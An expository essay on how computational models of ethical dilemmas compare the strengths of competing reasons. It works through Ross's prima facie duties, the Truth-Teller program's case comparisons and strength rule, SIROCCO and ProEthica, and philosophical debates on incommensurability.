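# Comparing the strengths of competing reasons in computational models of ethical dilemmas

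## What is a reason, and what makes one reason stronger than another?

An ethical dilemma is a choice in which some facts count in favour of an action and others count against it, so settling it means deciding which side is stronger. Computational models of ethical dilemmas are programs that represent the facts on both sides and compare them. An early example is Truth-Teller, a 1990s program from the University of Pittsburgh that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. People now put similar questions to language models. This work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people and each other, and it takes much of its basic vocabulary from moral philosophy.

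Philosophers often use "moral dilemma" more narrowly. Under one definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) takes up, a person faces a moral dilemma when they ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither obligation overrides the other. The looser sense is more useful for programs because it includes cases where a right answer exists but is hard to find.

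A reason for or against an action is a fact that counts for or against it without settling by itself what to do. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of someone who could buy a plane ticket or donate the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is a reason to donate, but the fact that the doctors are on average 179 centimetres tall is not a reason for either option.

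Every reason has a side, for or against an action, and a strength (also called weight), which is how much it counts towards the overall verdict. Strength comes in degrees, but the verdict only classes the action as required, permissible or forbidden. A program that goes from reasons to a verdict therefore gives the same label whether one side wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

### Ross and the balance

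The classic account of this step comes from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, only by breaking the promise. He thought he should break it. G. E. Moore, whose theory was the main rival, would explain this by the greater good that helping produces. Ross argued instead that he had a duty to keep his promise and a duty to help, and that in these circumstances the duty to help was "more of a duty."

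Ross held that we have a prima facie duty to do an act if it is of some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it our actual duty if it were of no other morally significant kind. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. Prima facie duties can be read as moral reasons for or against an act, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this reading as controversial. It is the natural reading for anyone writing a program, and Ross wrote elsewhere that a promise constitutes a reason to fulfil it.

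Ross's provisional list of duties had seven entries: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. He later merged justice and self-improvement into a general duty to produce good, which leaves five.

The actual duty is the available act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The usual image is a pair of scales, with the reasons for an act in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. Ross preferred a comparison with mechanics, where gravity pulls a body towards each of its neighbours and the body's actual movement depends on all the forces together.

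On either image, the losing reason keeps its force. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise to a friend to help accident victims would feel compunction, though not shame, and would owe the friend some way of making up for it. But if someone promises to replace a player's violin string, and the player then falls ill and can never use the violin again, the promise no longer appears to bind and there is nothing to make up for. A program that deletes the losing reasons once it reaches a verdict cannot distinguish these two cases.

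Ross argued that the strength of a reason depends on more than the amount of good at stake. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. If only the good produced matters, the promise should be broken, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. His opponents replied that keeping promises builds general trust and breaking them damages it, so the real totals are 1,000 + *x* for keeping and 1,001 − *y* for breaking. Ross answered by raising the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, with *z* as small as one likes. After subtracting *y* for the lost trust, breaking the promise still produces *z* more good than keeping it. His opponents must then accept that this tiny difference is enough to justify breaking the promise.

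A utilitarian who is willing to reject common opinion can accept that conclusion, so the argument persuades only people who share Ross's judgement about promises. On their view, a program must calculate more than benefits to determine how strong the reasons are.

Ross offered very little guidance on finding the strengths of reasons, which is awkward for a programmer. He said that no general rules exist for estimating them, except that promises, reparation and the return of services carry a great deal of weight, and that not harming people is more binding than helping them. Even this much is disputed. David McNaughton has argued that Ross's theory has no coherent way to call one kind of duty more binding than another in general; *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) defends a reading on which it does. According to McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011),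 Ross denies that there is an algorithm, and all one can do is contemplate the possible actions and the considerations in their favour.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning, calling the duty to the accident victims "stronger" only embellishes the conclusion that it is the one to act on. We don't first measure the two duties and then find out what to do. If this is right in general, a program can derive verdicts from strengths only if it gets the strengths from something other than the verdict on the current case, such as a programmer's rules or people's verdicts on earlier cases.

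In *Reasoning with Reasons*, Star offers a definition, developed with Stephen Kearns, that would give strength some independent content. On this definition, a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it, and the reason is stronger the more probable it makes that conclusion. If a stranger's sickness makes it 90 per cent probable that one ought to stop and help, and a promise to meet a friend for coffee makes it 60 per cent probable that one ought not to, the first reason outweighs the second. Jonathan Way instead defines reasons as premises of good reasoning, and T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit hold that the notion is too basic to define. Star's definition does little to solve the practical problem, since a program would now need the probabilities.

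### Victor's case

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a test case for the program Truth-Teller about Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind Victor has never handled, and he must decide whether to tell the client about his inexperience. The program's description of the case lists six reasons and who benefits from each.

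| Reason | Side | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The client's right to know of Victor's inexperience | Tell | Client |
| Information a buyer needs to make an informed choice | Tell | Client |
| Possible future harm to the client | Tell | Client |
| Goodwill that may pay off later | Tell | Victor |
| Money | Stay silent | Victor |
| Professional standing and opportunities | Stay silent | Victor |

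Both reasons for silence benefit Victor alone. According to McNaughton and Rawling, Ross never counts self-interest among the considerations that settle a duty. (Ross himself does allow a duty to produce one's own pleasure, provided one thinks of it as an objective good and not simply as one's own.) On a strict Rossian account, then, almost nothing counts in favor of silence, and Victor has no dilemma. McLaren and Ashley deliberately included the selfish reasons because they wanted a program that could tell selfish reasons from selfless ones. Choosing which reasons to include is therefore a moral decision made before any weighing begins.

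The reasons for telling also need interpretation. Ross held that entering a conversation implies a promise not to lie, but Victor would be keeping quiet rather than lying, and it is not obvious that a seller has to volunteer every truth about what is on sale. The client's right to know probably comes more from the special position of a lawyer, on whom the client depends, than from any general duty of honesty.

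### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Victor has to compare reasons within one case, deciding whether the reasons for telling outweigh the money and the professional standing. Truth-Teller instead compared the same kind of reason across two cases. McLaren and Ashley paired Victor with Terry, a Little League coach who discovers mid-season that his star player is three months over age. Both men have fairness as a reason to speak up, Victor towards his client and Terry towards the players on the other teams. The program's output includes the argument that this reason is stronger in Victor's case because the relationship between lawyer and client involves more trust and duty.

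Even if that is correct, it does not follow that Victor should tell. Fairness may be a stronger reason for telling in Victor's case than in Terry's and still be weaker than Victor's reasons for silence. To reach a verdict from the comparison between cases, a program needs at least two more premises. The first is that fairness is enough to settle Terry's case in favour of telling. The second is that Victor's reasons for silence, taken together, are no stronger than Terry's. If both are true, Victor should tell, with even stronger reason than Terry.

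Even that inference assumes that reasons behave the same way in both settings. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has warned against this assumption, because a factor may matter more in one pair of cases than in another.

### What a ranking can look like

Reasons can be ranked by strength in different ways, and the kind of ranking determines what a program can infer when one reason is stronger than another. The gradings and numbers below are invented.

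One reason dominates another if it scores higher in at least one respect and lower in none. Three of Victor's reasons can be graded by how much trust is involved and how serious the consequences are. The client's right to know scores high on trust and moderate on seriousness. The buyer's need for information, which any shopkeeper's customer also has, scores low on trust and moderate on seriousness. The possible harm scores low on trust and high on seriousness. Both the right to know and the possible harm dominate the buyer's need for information, and a program can conclude this without knowing whether trust matters more than seriousness. Dominance does not rank the right to know against the possible harm, because each scores higher in one respect.

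The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A program can chain its comparisons, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. For an unranked pair, it has to withhold judgement or ask someone, and it should not record a tie. If the right to know and the possible harm were exactly equal, making the harm slightly more serious would make it the stronger reason, whereas under dominance the pair would stay unranked. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps reflect missing information or reasons that nobody could rank.

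A complete ranking has no such gaps, so it settles any contest between two single reasons. Suppose Victor's reasons rank as follows, from strongest to weakest: right to know, possible harm, money, buyer's information, professional standing, goodwill. This ranking can sometimes settle a contest between groups of reasons too. The right to know is stronger than money, and the buyer's information is stronger than professional standing, so each reason for silence can be matched with a stronger reason for telling, and two more reasons for telling are left over. Telling wins, provided that swapping a reason for a stronger one, or adding another reason to a side, never weakens that side.

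However, the method fails quickly. Suppose the right to know is the only reason left for telling. It is stronger than money and stronger than professional standing, but we can't tell from the ranking whether it is stronger than both together. If strengths are simply added, it is stronger with values of 10, 4 and 3 but not with 5, 4 and 3, and both sets of values fit the same ranking.

Lexical priority avoids the problem by stipulating a fixed ranking. As in dictionary order, the higher consideration always decides, and a lower one only breaks ties. If the client's rights have lexical priority over Victor's gains, he must tell, whether the fee is five hundred dollars or five million. The program does not need to assign the fee a number, and it always checks the higher consideration first. John Rawls ordered his two principles of justice this way, with basic rights ahead of the distribution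 of social benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ross raises the objection that a massive benefit for the worst off might justify a trivial violation of a right. Ross's accident example raises the same objection to Kant, who, according to Ross, allowed no exception to promise-keeping to relieve distress.

With numbers, a program can trade a large amount of one thing against a small amount of another, but which comparisons are meaningful depends on the scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. On a ratio scale, such as kilograms, zero means there is none of the thing, so it makes sense to say "twice as much".

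The distinction between interval and ratio scales matters when strengths are added. Suppose the right to know, with a strength of 5, favours telling, while money, with 3, and professional standing, with 1, favour silence. Telling wins by 5 to 4. An interval scale allows the zero to be moved, so we can add 10 to every strength. Silence then wins by 24 to 15, because it has two reasons and gains 20 while telling gains only 10. A ratio scale allows only multiplying every strength by the same positive number. Doubling them gives 10 to 8, and telling still wins.

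Victor has four reasons on one side and two on the other, so a program that adds up their strengths has to measure them on a ratio scale and assume that strengths can be added at all. The zero is easy to set, because an irrelevant fact, such as the doctors' height, has a strength of zero. The unit is harder to set, because someone has to decide how many dollars of Victor's fee weigh as much as his client's right to know.

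## How did Truth-Teller compare the reasons in two dilemmas?

Truth-Teller gave each reason a few labels, such as "high trust" or "altruistic", matched the reasons in one dilemma with similar reasons in another, and wrote a few paragraphs about which reasons were stronger in which case. Because it used no numbers, it never had to work out how many dollars of Victor's fee weigh as much as his client's right to know.

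McLaren and Ashley built Truth-Teller for what they call weak analytic domains, fields such as law and practical ethics where people have to justify their decisions by argument because they can't prove them correct. According to *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, which rules out first-order logic and the other tools logicians favour. Comparing cases seemed to avoid this problem.

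### Casuistry

The idea came from casuistry, the practice of settling a moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers people already accept. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin championed its revival in medical ethics with *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), Arras explains why people working in hospitals wanted something like this. In the 1970s, many philosophers hoped to find the best moral theory and apply it to medical problems. But philosophers had argued over which theory was best for more than two thousand years without a clear winner. An adviser could instead tell the staff what a Kantian, a utilitarian and a natural rights theorist would each do, but this was little help to a nurse who had not chosen between them. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had more success with four principles: autonomy, doing good, not harming, and justice.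 Like Ross, they gave none of the principles priority in advance. Many clinicians still found the approach too abstract to use.

A casuist starts from the facts of the case and looks for the maxims that bear on it. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* describes maxims as short, rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth" or "be compassionate". To decide which maxim should govern the case, the casuist compares it with paradigm cases, which have a generally accepted solution. The answer becomes less certain the further the case is from its paradigm.

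McLaren and Ashley took their outline from the medical ethicist Carson Strong, who proposed five steps in 1988:

1. Identify the general principles, and the duties of particular roles, that bear on the situation.
2. List the possible courses of action.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ from one another. Strong calls these factors.
4. For each option, find a real or invented paradigm case in which that option would be justified, and name the principle that justifies it.
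5. Compare the present case with the paradigms and decide which it is closest to, judging by the factors.

For Victor, the inexperienced lawyer, a paradigm for telling might be a surgeon about to perform an operation for the first time. A paradigm for staying silent might be an accountant who has never filled in a particular form but can easily look up how. Victor should tell if his case is closer to the surgeon's.

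Truth-Teller carries out only part of Strong's procedure. It can compare any two cases in the way the last step requires, but it does not measure how close they are overall. Its description of a case also leaves out what the person should do, so it could not apply one case's answer to another even if it found them nearly identical.

*Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* notes two weaknesses of casuistry, that its analogies can be subjective and that values may change between an old case and a new one. A program lets anyone inspect the categories behind its analogies, but somebody still has to choose them. The ethicist Richard Zaner objected to using categories at all, in a dispute with Jonsen that *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* recounts. He thought that an ethics consultant should listen and ask questions until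 patients find a way forward they can live with, instead of fitting them into a scheme. Truth-Teller is open to this objection because its categories exist before anyone describes a case to it.

### What the program knew about a case

Truth-Teller could not read the stories. Goodall (2014) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that the program's cases had to be entered as symbols. Each description consists of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action.

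The people in each dilemma are the truth teller, who decides whether to tell the truth, the truth receiver, who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. In one case, Terry coaches a Little League team whose star player, Sammie, is over-age. The truth receiver is the league authority, and the decision also affects Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on the other teams.

Truth-Teller has a hierarchy of about 80 types of relationship, including family, business and acquaintance. More abstract types, such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relationships, let the program infer something about a relationship from its type. For example, it can infer a high level of trust between a lawyer and a client.

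In every case, one possible action is to tell the truth and another is to lie or keep silent. Some cases have a third option. In McLaren and Ashley's example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and could talk to him before deciding whether to tell his mother. Neither Victor nor Terry has an option like this in the program's description.

The reasons also form a hierarchy. At the top are four general reasons for telling the truth or not, which McLaren and Ashley based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason falls under one of these. Terry has four reasons:

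| Reason | Side | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an example of honesty for children | Tell | Sammie, the teammates, players on other teams |
| Enforcing the rules of the game | Tell | Players on other teams |
| Competitive advantage | Stay silent | Terry, Sammie, the teammates |
| Avoiding emotional distress | Stay silent | Sammie |

The hierarchy lets the program match reasons that look different. For example, a client's right to know about a lawyer's inexperience and a rule about the age of baseball players both fall under fairness.

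### Victor against Terry

The program compares two cases in four phases, which McLaren and Ashley call alignment, qualification, marshaling and interpretation.

Alignment pairs up the similar parts of the two cases. Telling the truth in Victor's case matches telling the truth in Terry's. Victor's two rights to disclosure, which concern his inexperience and the information a buyer needs, match Terry's reason to enforce the rules, because all three are kinds of fairness. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

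In the qualification phase, the program first labels the reasons within each case. The labels that can raise or lower a reason's strength are called qualifiers. They cover trust, duty, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it. The program also grades criticality, which is how serious the consequences behind the reason are. Two of the reasons that fall under fairness get these labels:

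| Label | Victor: client's right to know of his inexperience | Terry: enforcing the rules | What the program bases it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | High | Average | The relationship |
| Duty | High | Average | The relationship |
| Principled | Yes | Yes | A link to an ethical principle |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes | Who benefits |
| Criticality | Average | Average | Consequences mentioned in the story |

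The principle behind Victor's reason is that professionals should disclose their inexperience when somebody depends on them. The criticality of that reason is average only because the story mentions no critical consequences. The grade would presumably have been higher if the story had mentioned that a mistake would bankrupt the client. Arras complains that the early case studies in bioethics were "thin", because they were rarely longer than a few paragraphs and included little about the people in them. Victor's story is three sentences long, so the grades depend heavily on what its author left out.

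The program then labels the matches between the cases. It marks the fairness match as stronger for Victor because of the higher trust and duty.

Marshaling means choosing what to put in the argument. The program first assigns the pair of cases to one of five comparison contexts:

| Context | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons | The cases share similar reasons for telling and similar reasons for not telling |
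| Comparable dilemmas, similar criticality | The possible consequences are critical in both cases |
| Comparable reasons | The cases share similar reasons on one side only |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different reasons | The cases share no similar reasons for the same action |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality | The possible consequences differ too much in seriousness |

Victor and Terry both have fairness as a reason to tell and producing a benefit as a reason not to, since not telling would gain Victor money and standing and give Terry's team an advantage. The pair therefore falls into the context of comparable dilemmas with similar reasons. In this context, the program first presents the similarities, then selects whatever supports an argument that one man has a stronger case for telling than the other.

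The interpretation phase turns the selection into English. The program follows a path through a network, producing roughly one sentence at each step. Each of the five contexts has its own part of the network.

The resulting text contains one argument that Victor has the stronger case for telling, which is the higher trust and duty behind fairness. It contains four arguments for Terry:

- Terry can set an example of honesty for children, and Victor has no such reason.
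- Terry's reason for silence is weaker, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
- Terry's reasons for telling are all principled, whereas one of Victor's is not.
- Terry's reasons for telling are all altruistic, whereas one of Victor's is selfish.

The last two arguments both rest on the future goodwill that honesty might earn Victor, which is both his unprincipled reason and his selfish reason. If the person describing the case had left goodwill out, both arguments would disappear and Victor's case for telling would look stronger next to Terry's. The extra reason to tell therefore weakens his case for telling. This would make sense if the program were judging how admirable Victor's motives are, but it is an odd way to measure how strongly the reasons support telling, since Victor's potential gain does not weaken the client's right to know.

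It also conflicts with the condition that adding a reason to a side never weakens that side, which applies when groups of reasons are compared by a ranking alone. A program that labels each reason as selfish or altruistic can still meet this condition if it compares the selfish reason separately, instead of letting that reason lower the grade of the whole action.

The output doesn't include a judgment of which man has the stronger case overall. Counting one argument against four doesn't measure the strength of either case, and the program has no way to weigh the trust between a lawyer and client against the value of an example to children.

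### Victor against Josh

The program produces a very different text when it compares Victor with Josh. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives.

Here the text begins with the difference in consequences. Judy's life is at stake, which makes the two dilemmas difficult to compare, and her family would be distressed if she were murdered. Victor's reasons on both sides are far less critical, and the program only lists them. It assigns the pair to the context of incomparable dilemmas with different criticality, where it does not argue about which person has the stronger case for telling.

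"Incomparable" here means only that a detailed comparison would not be useful. Philosophers call two things incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

The pair also seems to fit another of the five contexts, incomparable dilemmas with different reasons, in which the two cases share no similar reasons for the same action. The output lists only reasons for Josh not to tell, and these concern avoiding harm, while Victor's reasons for not telling concern producing benefit. Since the published definitions can overlap, the program must have some order of preference among them. The order matters because the chosen context determines what a reader sees first, and opening with Judy's danger is clearly better than opening with the remark that Victor and Josh have different sorts of reasons.

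### When is one reason stronger than another?

McLaren and Ashley give the rule for comparing strengths in a footnote. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Criticality condition:** X has higher criticality than Y.
- **Qualifier condition:** X is stronger than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and weaker on none of them.

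The qualifier condition is dominance applied to four labels, and it gives the right result for Victor and Terry. Their reasons have the same criticality and are equal on altruism and principle, but Victor's is higher on trust and duty, so his is stronger.

Read literally, though, the rule can make each of two reasons stronger than the other. Suppose a woman is selling her car to a stranger and knows that its brakes are failing. The buyer's right to know has high criticality, but trust and duty between seller and buyer are average. The right of Victor's client to know has average criticality and high trust and duty. Both reasons are altruistic and principled. The car buyer's right is stronger by the criticality condition, but the client's is stronger by the qualifier condition.

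No ranking can contain both results. Truth-Teller may seldom have had this problem, because when two cases differ greatly in criticality, it can assign them to a context in which it does not argue about relative strength. A program that used the same rule to reach verdicts would not avoid the problem in this way.

The simplest repair is to apply the qualifier condition only when the two reasons are equally critical. X is then stronger than Y if X is more critical, or if they are equally critical and X dominates Y on the four qualifiers. Under this rule, the car buyer's right to know is stronger than the client's, and the reverse no longer holds.

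The repaired rule produces a partial order. No reason can be stronger than itself, since it can't be more critical than itself or higher than itself on any qualifier. The rule is also transitive, meaning that if X is stronger than Y and Y is stronger than Z, then X is stronger than Z. In such a case, X is at least as critical as Y, and Y is at least as critical as Z. If either pair differs in criticality, X is more critical than Z and therefore stronger. If all three are equally critical, X dominates Y and Y dominates Z on the qualifiers, so X dominates Z and is again stronger.

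The rule leaves some pairs of reasons unranked. Suppose one person has damaged a bicycle that a close friend lent him, and a tax official discovers that a taxpayer has paid too much. Each has a reason of fairness to speak up, and both reasons are altruistic, principled and of average criticality. If trust is high and duty average between the friends, while duty is high and trust average between the official and the taxpayer, each reason is higher on one qualifier and lower on another, so neither is stronger under the rule. The same happens when two reasons have identical labels, so the program needs a separate check to tell conflicting labels from identical ones.

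This repair gives criticality lexical priority, so a single step up in criticality outweighs any difference in trust, duty, altruism and principle together. Suppose a fraudster's reason to lie is that the truth would send him to prison, and the program grades this reason as highly critical. It would rank above the right of Victor's client to know that Victor is inexperienced, even though it is selfish and unprincipled. Anyone who rejects that ranking needs a different repair, and there are at least two.

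One option is to treat criticality as a fifth label with no special status and require dominance on all five. This also gives a partial order, but it ranks far fewer pairs. If criticality, trust and duty have three levels each, and altruism and principle are yes or no, there are 108 possible sets of labels and 5,778 pairs of sets.

| Version of the rule | One reason is stronger | Each is stronger than the other | Neither is stronger |
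|---|---|---|---|
| As published, read literally | 3,888 | 864 | 1,026 |
| Criticality first, qualifiers only if it is equal | 4,752 | 0 | 1,026 |
| Dominance on all five labels | 1,836 | 0 | 3,942 |

Under the literal rule, about 15 per cent of the pairs are contradictory. Putting criticality first leaves about 18 per cent unranked, and requiring dominance on all five labels leaves about 68 per cent unranked. These figures count combinations of labels, and real cases would not be spread evenly across them, but they show how much of the ranking comes from putting criticality first.

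The other repair is to keep the literal rule and withhold judgement whenever it gives contradictory results. This looks cautious, but it breaks the chaining that makes a partial order useful. Take three reasons that are level on altruism and principle:

| Reason | Criticality | Trust | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Average | Average |
| B | Average | Low | High |
| C | Low | High | Average |

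A is stronger than B because A is more critical and B does not dominate it on the qualifiers. B is stronger than C for the same reason. But C has more trust than A and equal duty, so the two conditions contradict each other for A and C. The program therefore has to leave A and C unranked, even though a user who had seen the first two results would reasonably conclude that A is stronger than C.

### What five ethicists thought of it

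McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts in two experiments. In the first, the ethicists received 20 comparisons that the program had written for randomly chosen pairs of cases, one written by a graduate student in medical ethics, and one by a law professor. They knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones or how many. McLaren and Ashley told them to grade the texts like undergraduates' short answers, ignoring grammar and awkward wording unless it damaged the substance.

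The ethicists scored each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. In the second experiment, they graded five more texts as a set. These texts compared Victor with other people, including Terry and Josh.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
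| 5 by the program about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The program did clearly worse than the people on average, but two of its texts scored higher than one of the two human texts on all three measures. The averages for the human texts imply that this one had mean scores of only about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. The other human text had the highest mean scores of all, with 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8.

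McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison. They also never had the program and a person write about the same pair of cases, so the human texts may have covered easier or harder pairs. They thought a stricter design would have been premature because they wanted to find out whether the program was roughly within human range and how to improve it. They concluded that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

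They attributed the higher scores in the second experiment at least partly to the ethicists' better understanding of the task. Someone who sees Victor compared with both Terry and Josh can see that the program adapts its approach to each pair, which is hard to notice when every text is about different people. This explanation is plausible because context sensitivity rose from the lowest of the three scores to the highest. But the second experiment included no human texts, and scores for a set of five texts may not be comparable with scores for single texts.

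In their acknowledgements, McLaren and Ashley name five people who took part in the evaluation, including Carson Strong, whose procedure had inspired the program. The panel was therefore not wholly independent of the method. The ethicists also graded whole texts, so we can't tell from their scores whether they agreed with any particular judgement about which reason was stronger. They could have given a text a good mark for finding the relevant considerations even if it ranked some of them wrongly.

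In written comments, several ethicists criticised the lack of "what if" analysis. The program did not test how its comparison would change if, say, Victor had a more experienced colleague to check his work. McLaren and Ashley considered adding this analysis by modifying cases heuristically, as Ashley had done for legal cases in an earlier program, HYPO.

The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One objected to grouping Victor's professional standing with his financial gain as "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley suggested that a narrower category, such as selfish job benefits, might suit the two reasons better, or that people usually look for exact matches when they think about dilemmas. The criticism also matters for the strength rule, because the program compares strengths across cases only after it has matched the reasons. If fairness to a client and fairness to a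 rival baseball team are different kinds of reason, it is less clear what it means to call one stronger than the other.

### From comparing reasons to finding principles

Truth-Teller compares dilemmas and leaves the decision to the user. According to Goodall, its successor, SIROCCO, also avoids moral judgements and offers information that could help a person decide.

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) dealt with engineering ethics and drew on the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. When a user described a new case, the program looked for past cases and principles from the code that were likely to be relevant. Comparing the strengths of reasons was no longer the main task.

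McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, explains the idea of defining a principle by examples, which is called an extensional definition. An intensional definition would instead state the conditions under which the principle applies, so that a program could deduce whether a case falls under it. McLaren thought such definitions were difficult or impossible to write, because the principles are abstract and the facts are concrete. When experts explain their decisions, they often link a principle to particular facts, and a collection of these links shows what the principle means in practice. A duty to protect public safety, for instance, would be defined by the situations in which experts had applied it.

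McLaren tested SIROCCO against a version that lacked information about how experts had linked principles to facts. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant, and also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases.

SIROCCO also recorded the order of events, since it can matter a great deal whether an engineer warned a client before or after a building was finished. McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, tested this feature and found that it did not help SIROCCO retrieve principles and cases. They still expected the approach to be useful for legal cases.

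Both programs needed people to translate stories into symbols, which is slow and leaves many choices to the translator. Language models can now do much of that work. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) describe a system that builds on McLaren's approach, using language models to extract roles, principles, obligations, events and other elements from the text of engineering cases. A formal vocabulary restricts what the models can extract, and a person reviews the results. For a case about an engineer who used AI in design work, the system extracted more than 130 elements, including 18 principles and 18 obligations, and presented the case alongside 23 similar precedents. It also identified a tension between efficiency and competence and a conflict between delivering on time and validating the design. The user can adjust how the system describes such tensions, but in the published example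 it does not grade how strong each side is.

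## Can reasons of different kinds be compared at all?

Truth-Teller's rule for comparing strengths leaves some pairs of reasons unranked. Finer labels would make it possible to rank some of these pairs, but philosophers disagree about whether any method could rank them all. Programmers can't avoid taking a side, because if they give each option a single score, they assume that every pair of options can be ranked.

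### No common unit, or no ranking?

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both. They are incomparable if they have no ranking at all.

The idea of incommensurability began in mathematics. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recounts how the Pythagoreans found that the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Aristotle later applied the idea to values, suggesting that some differ too much to be measured in a single unit, such as money.

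Incommensurable things can still be compared. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, yet, as Chang points out in *Hard Choices* (2017), the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being. Similarly, nobody can say how many dollars Victor's client's right to know is worth, but it plainly outweighs a fee of five dollars.

Writers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, treated them as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is a stronger condition than lacking a common unit.

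### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options have none of the three usual rankings works by improving one of them slightly. Raz applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It also fits a moral case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in occupied Paris had to choose between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and leaving to join the Free French. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning, Sartre used the case to cast doubt on whether reasoning could answer such a question. Suppose the student has thought it through and judges as follows:

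1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining with a slightly better posting, where he would be a little more use, is better than joining with an ordinary one.
3. Joining with the better posting is still not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying. The better posting would then beat staying, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
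5. Joining is therefore neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good.

The first three steps are judgements about the case, and the rest follows from them by logic. *Hard Choices* adds two precautions. The improvement has to be large enough to notice, so if one dollop of cream doesn't clearly improve a slice of pie, the example should use two dollops and some cinnamon. It also has to be an improvement in what matters to the choice. If the student were promised a beach holiday for joining and wasn't swayed, that would prove nothing, because the holiday has no bearing on what he owes his mother or his country.

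The argument can also be made about the strength of reasons. The better posting slightly strengthens the student's reason to join, but that reason still doesn't outweigh his mother's need for him, so the two reasons were not equally strong to begin with.

### Comparing in some respect

Chang holds that every comparison needs a covering consideration, which is the respect in which two things are compared. A career in law may be better than one in music for financial security but not for giving someone a sense of purpose, and the question of which is better has no answer until we choose a respect. If the respect doesn't apply to the things, as when we ask whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, the comparison is meaningless, and nobody has to make it.

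A program that compares strengths therefore needs to specify what the strengths are for. This is difficult in Victor's case because his reasons for telling mostly concern what he owes his client, while his reasons for silence concern his own interests. Henry Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles. If he was right, the client's right to know and Victor's fee may not compete in any single respect, in which case the question of which is stronger overall would have no clear meaning.

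Chang argues that reasons of different kinds can sometimes be compared in a single respect. She uses what she calls nominal and notable cases, in which one item is a very poor example of its kind and the other an excellent one. A thimbleful of lemon sorbet and a generous slice of apple pie give different kinds of pleasure, but the pie is clearly more pleasurable overall. If the difference in kind made comparison impossible, it would do so here too. Ross's example of a trivial promise and a serious accident supports the same conclusion about reasons, since keeping promises and helping people are different kinds of duty.

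The argument refutes the view that a difference in kind always prevents comparison. It doesn't show that a good-sized bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie are comparable, and the student's dilemma is more like that case.

### Four readings of the argument

Raz concluded that options like these are incomparable. He thought that reason supports either choice and a person's wants can then decide between them. He also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. People are normally indignant when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, someone willing to compare the value of companionship and money is not capable of the kind of companionship that spouses have. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who chose the money was acting against reason.

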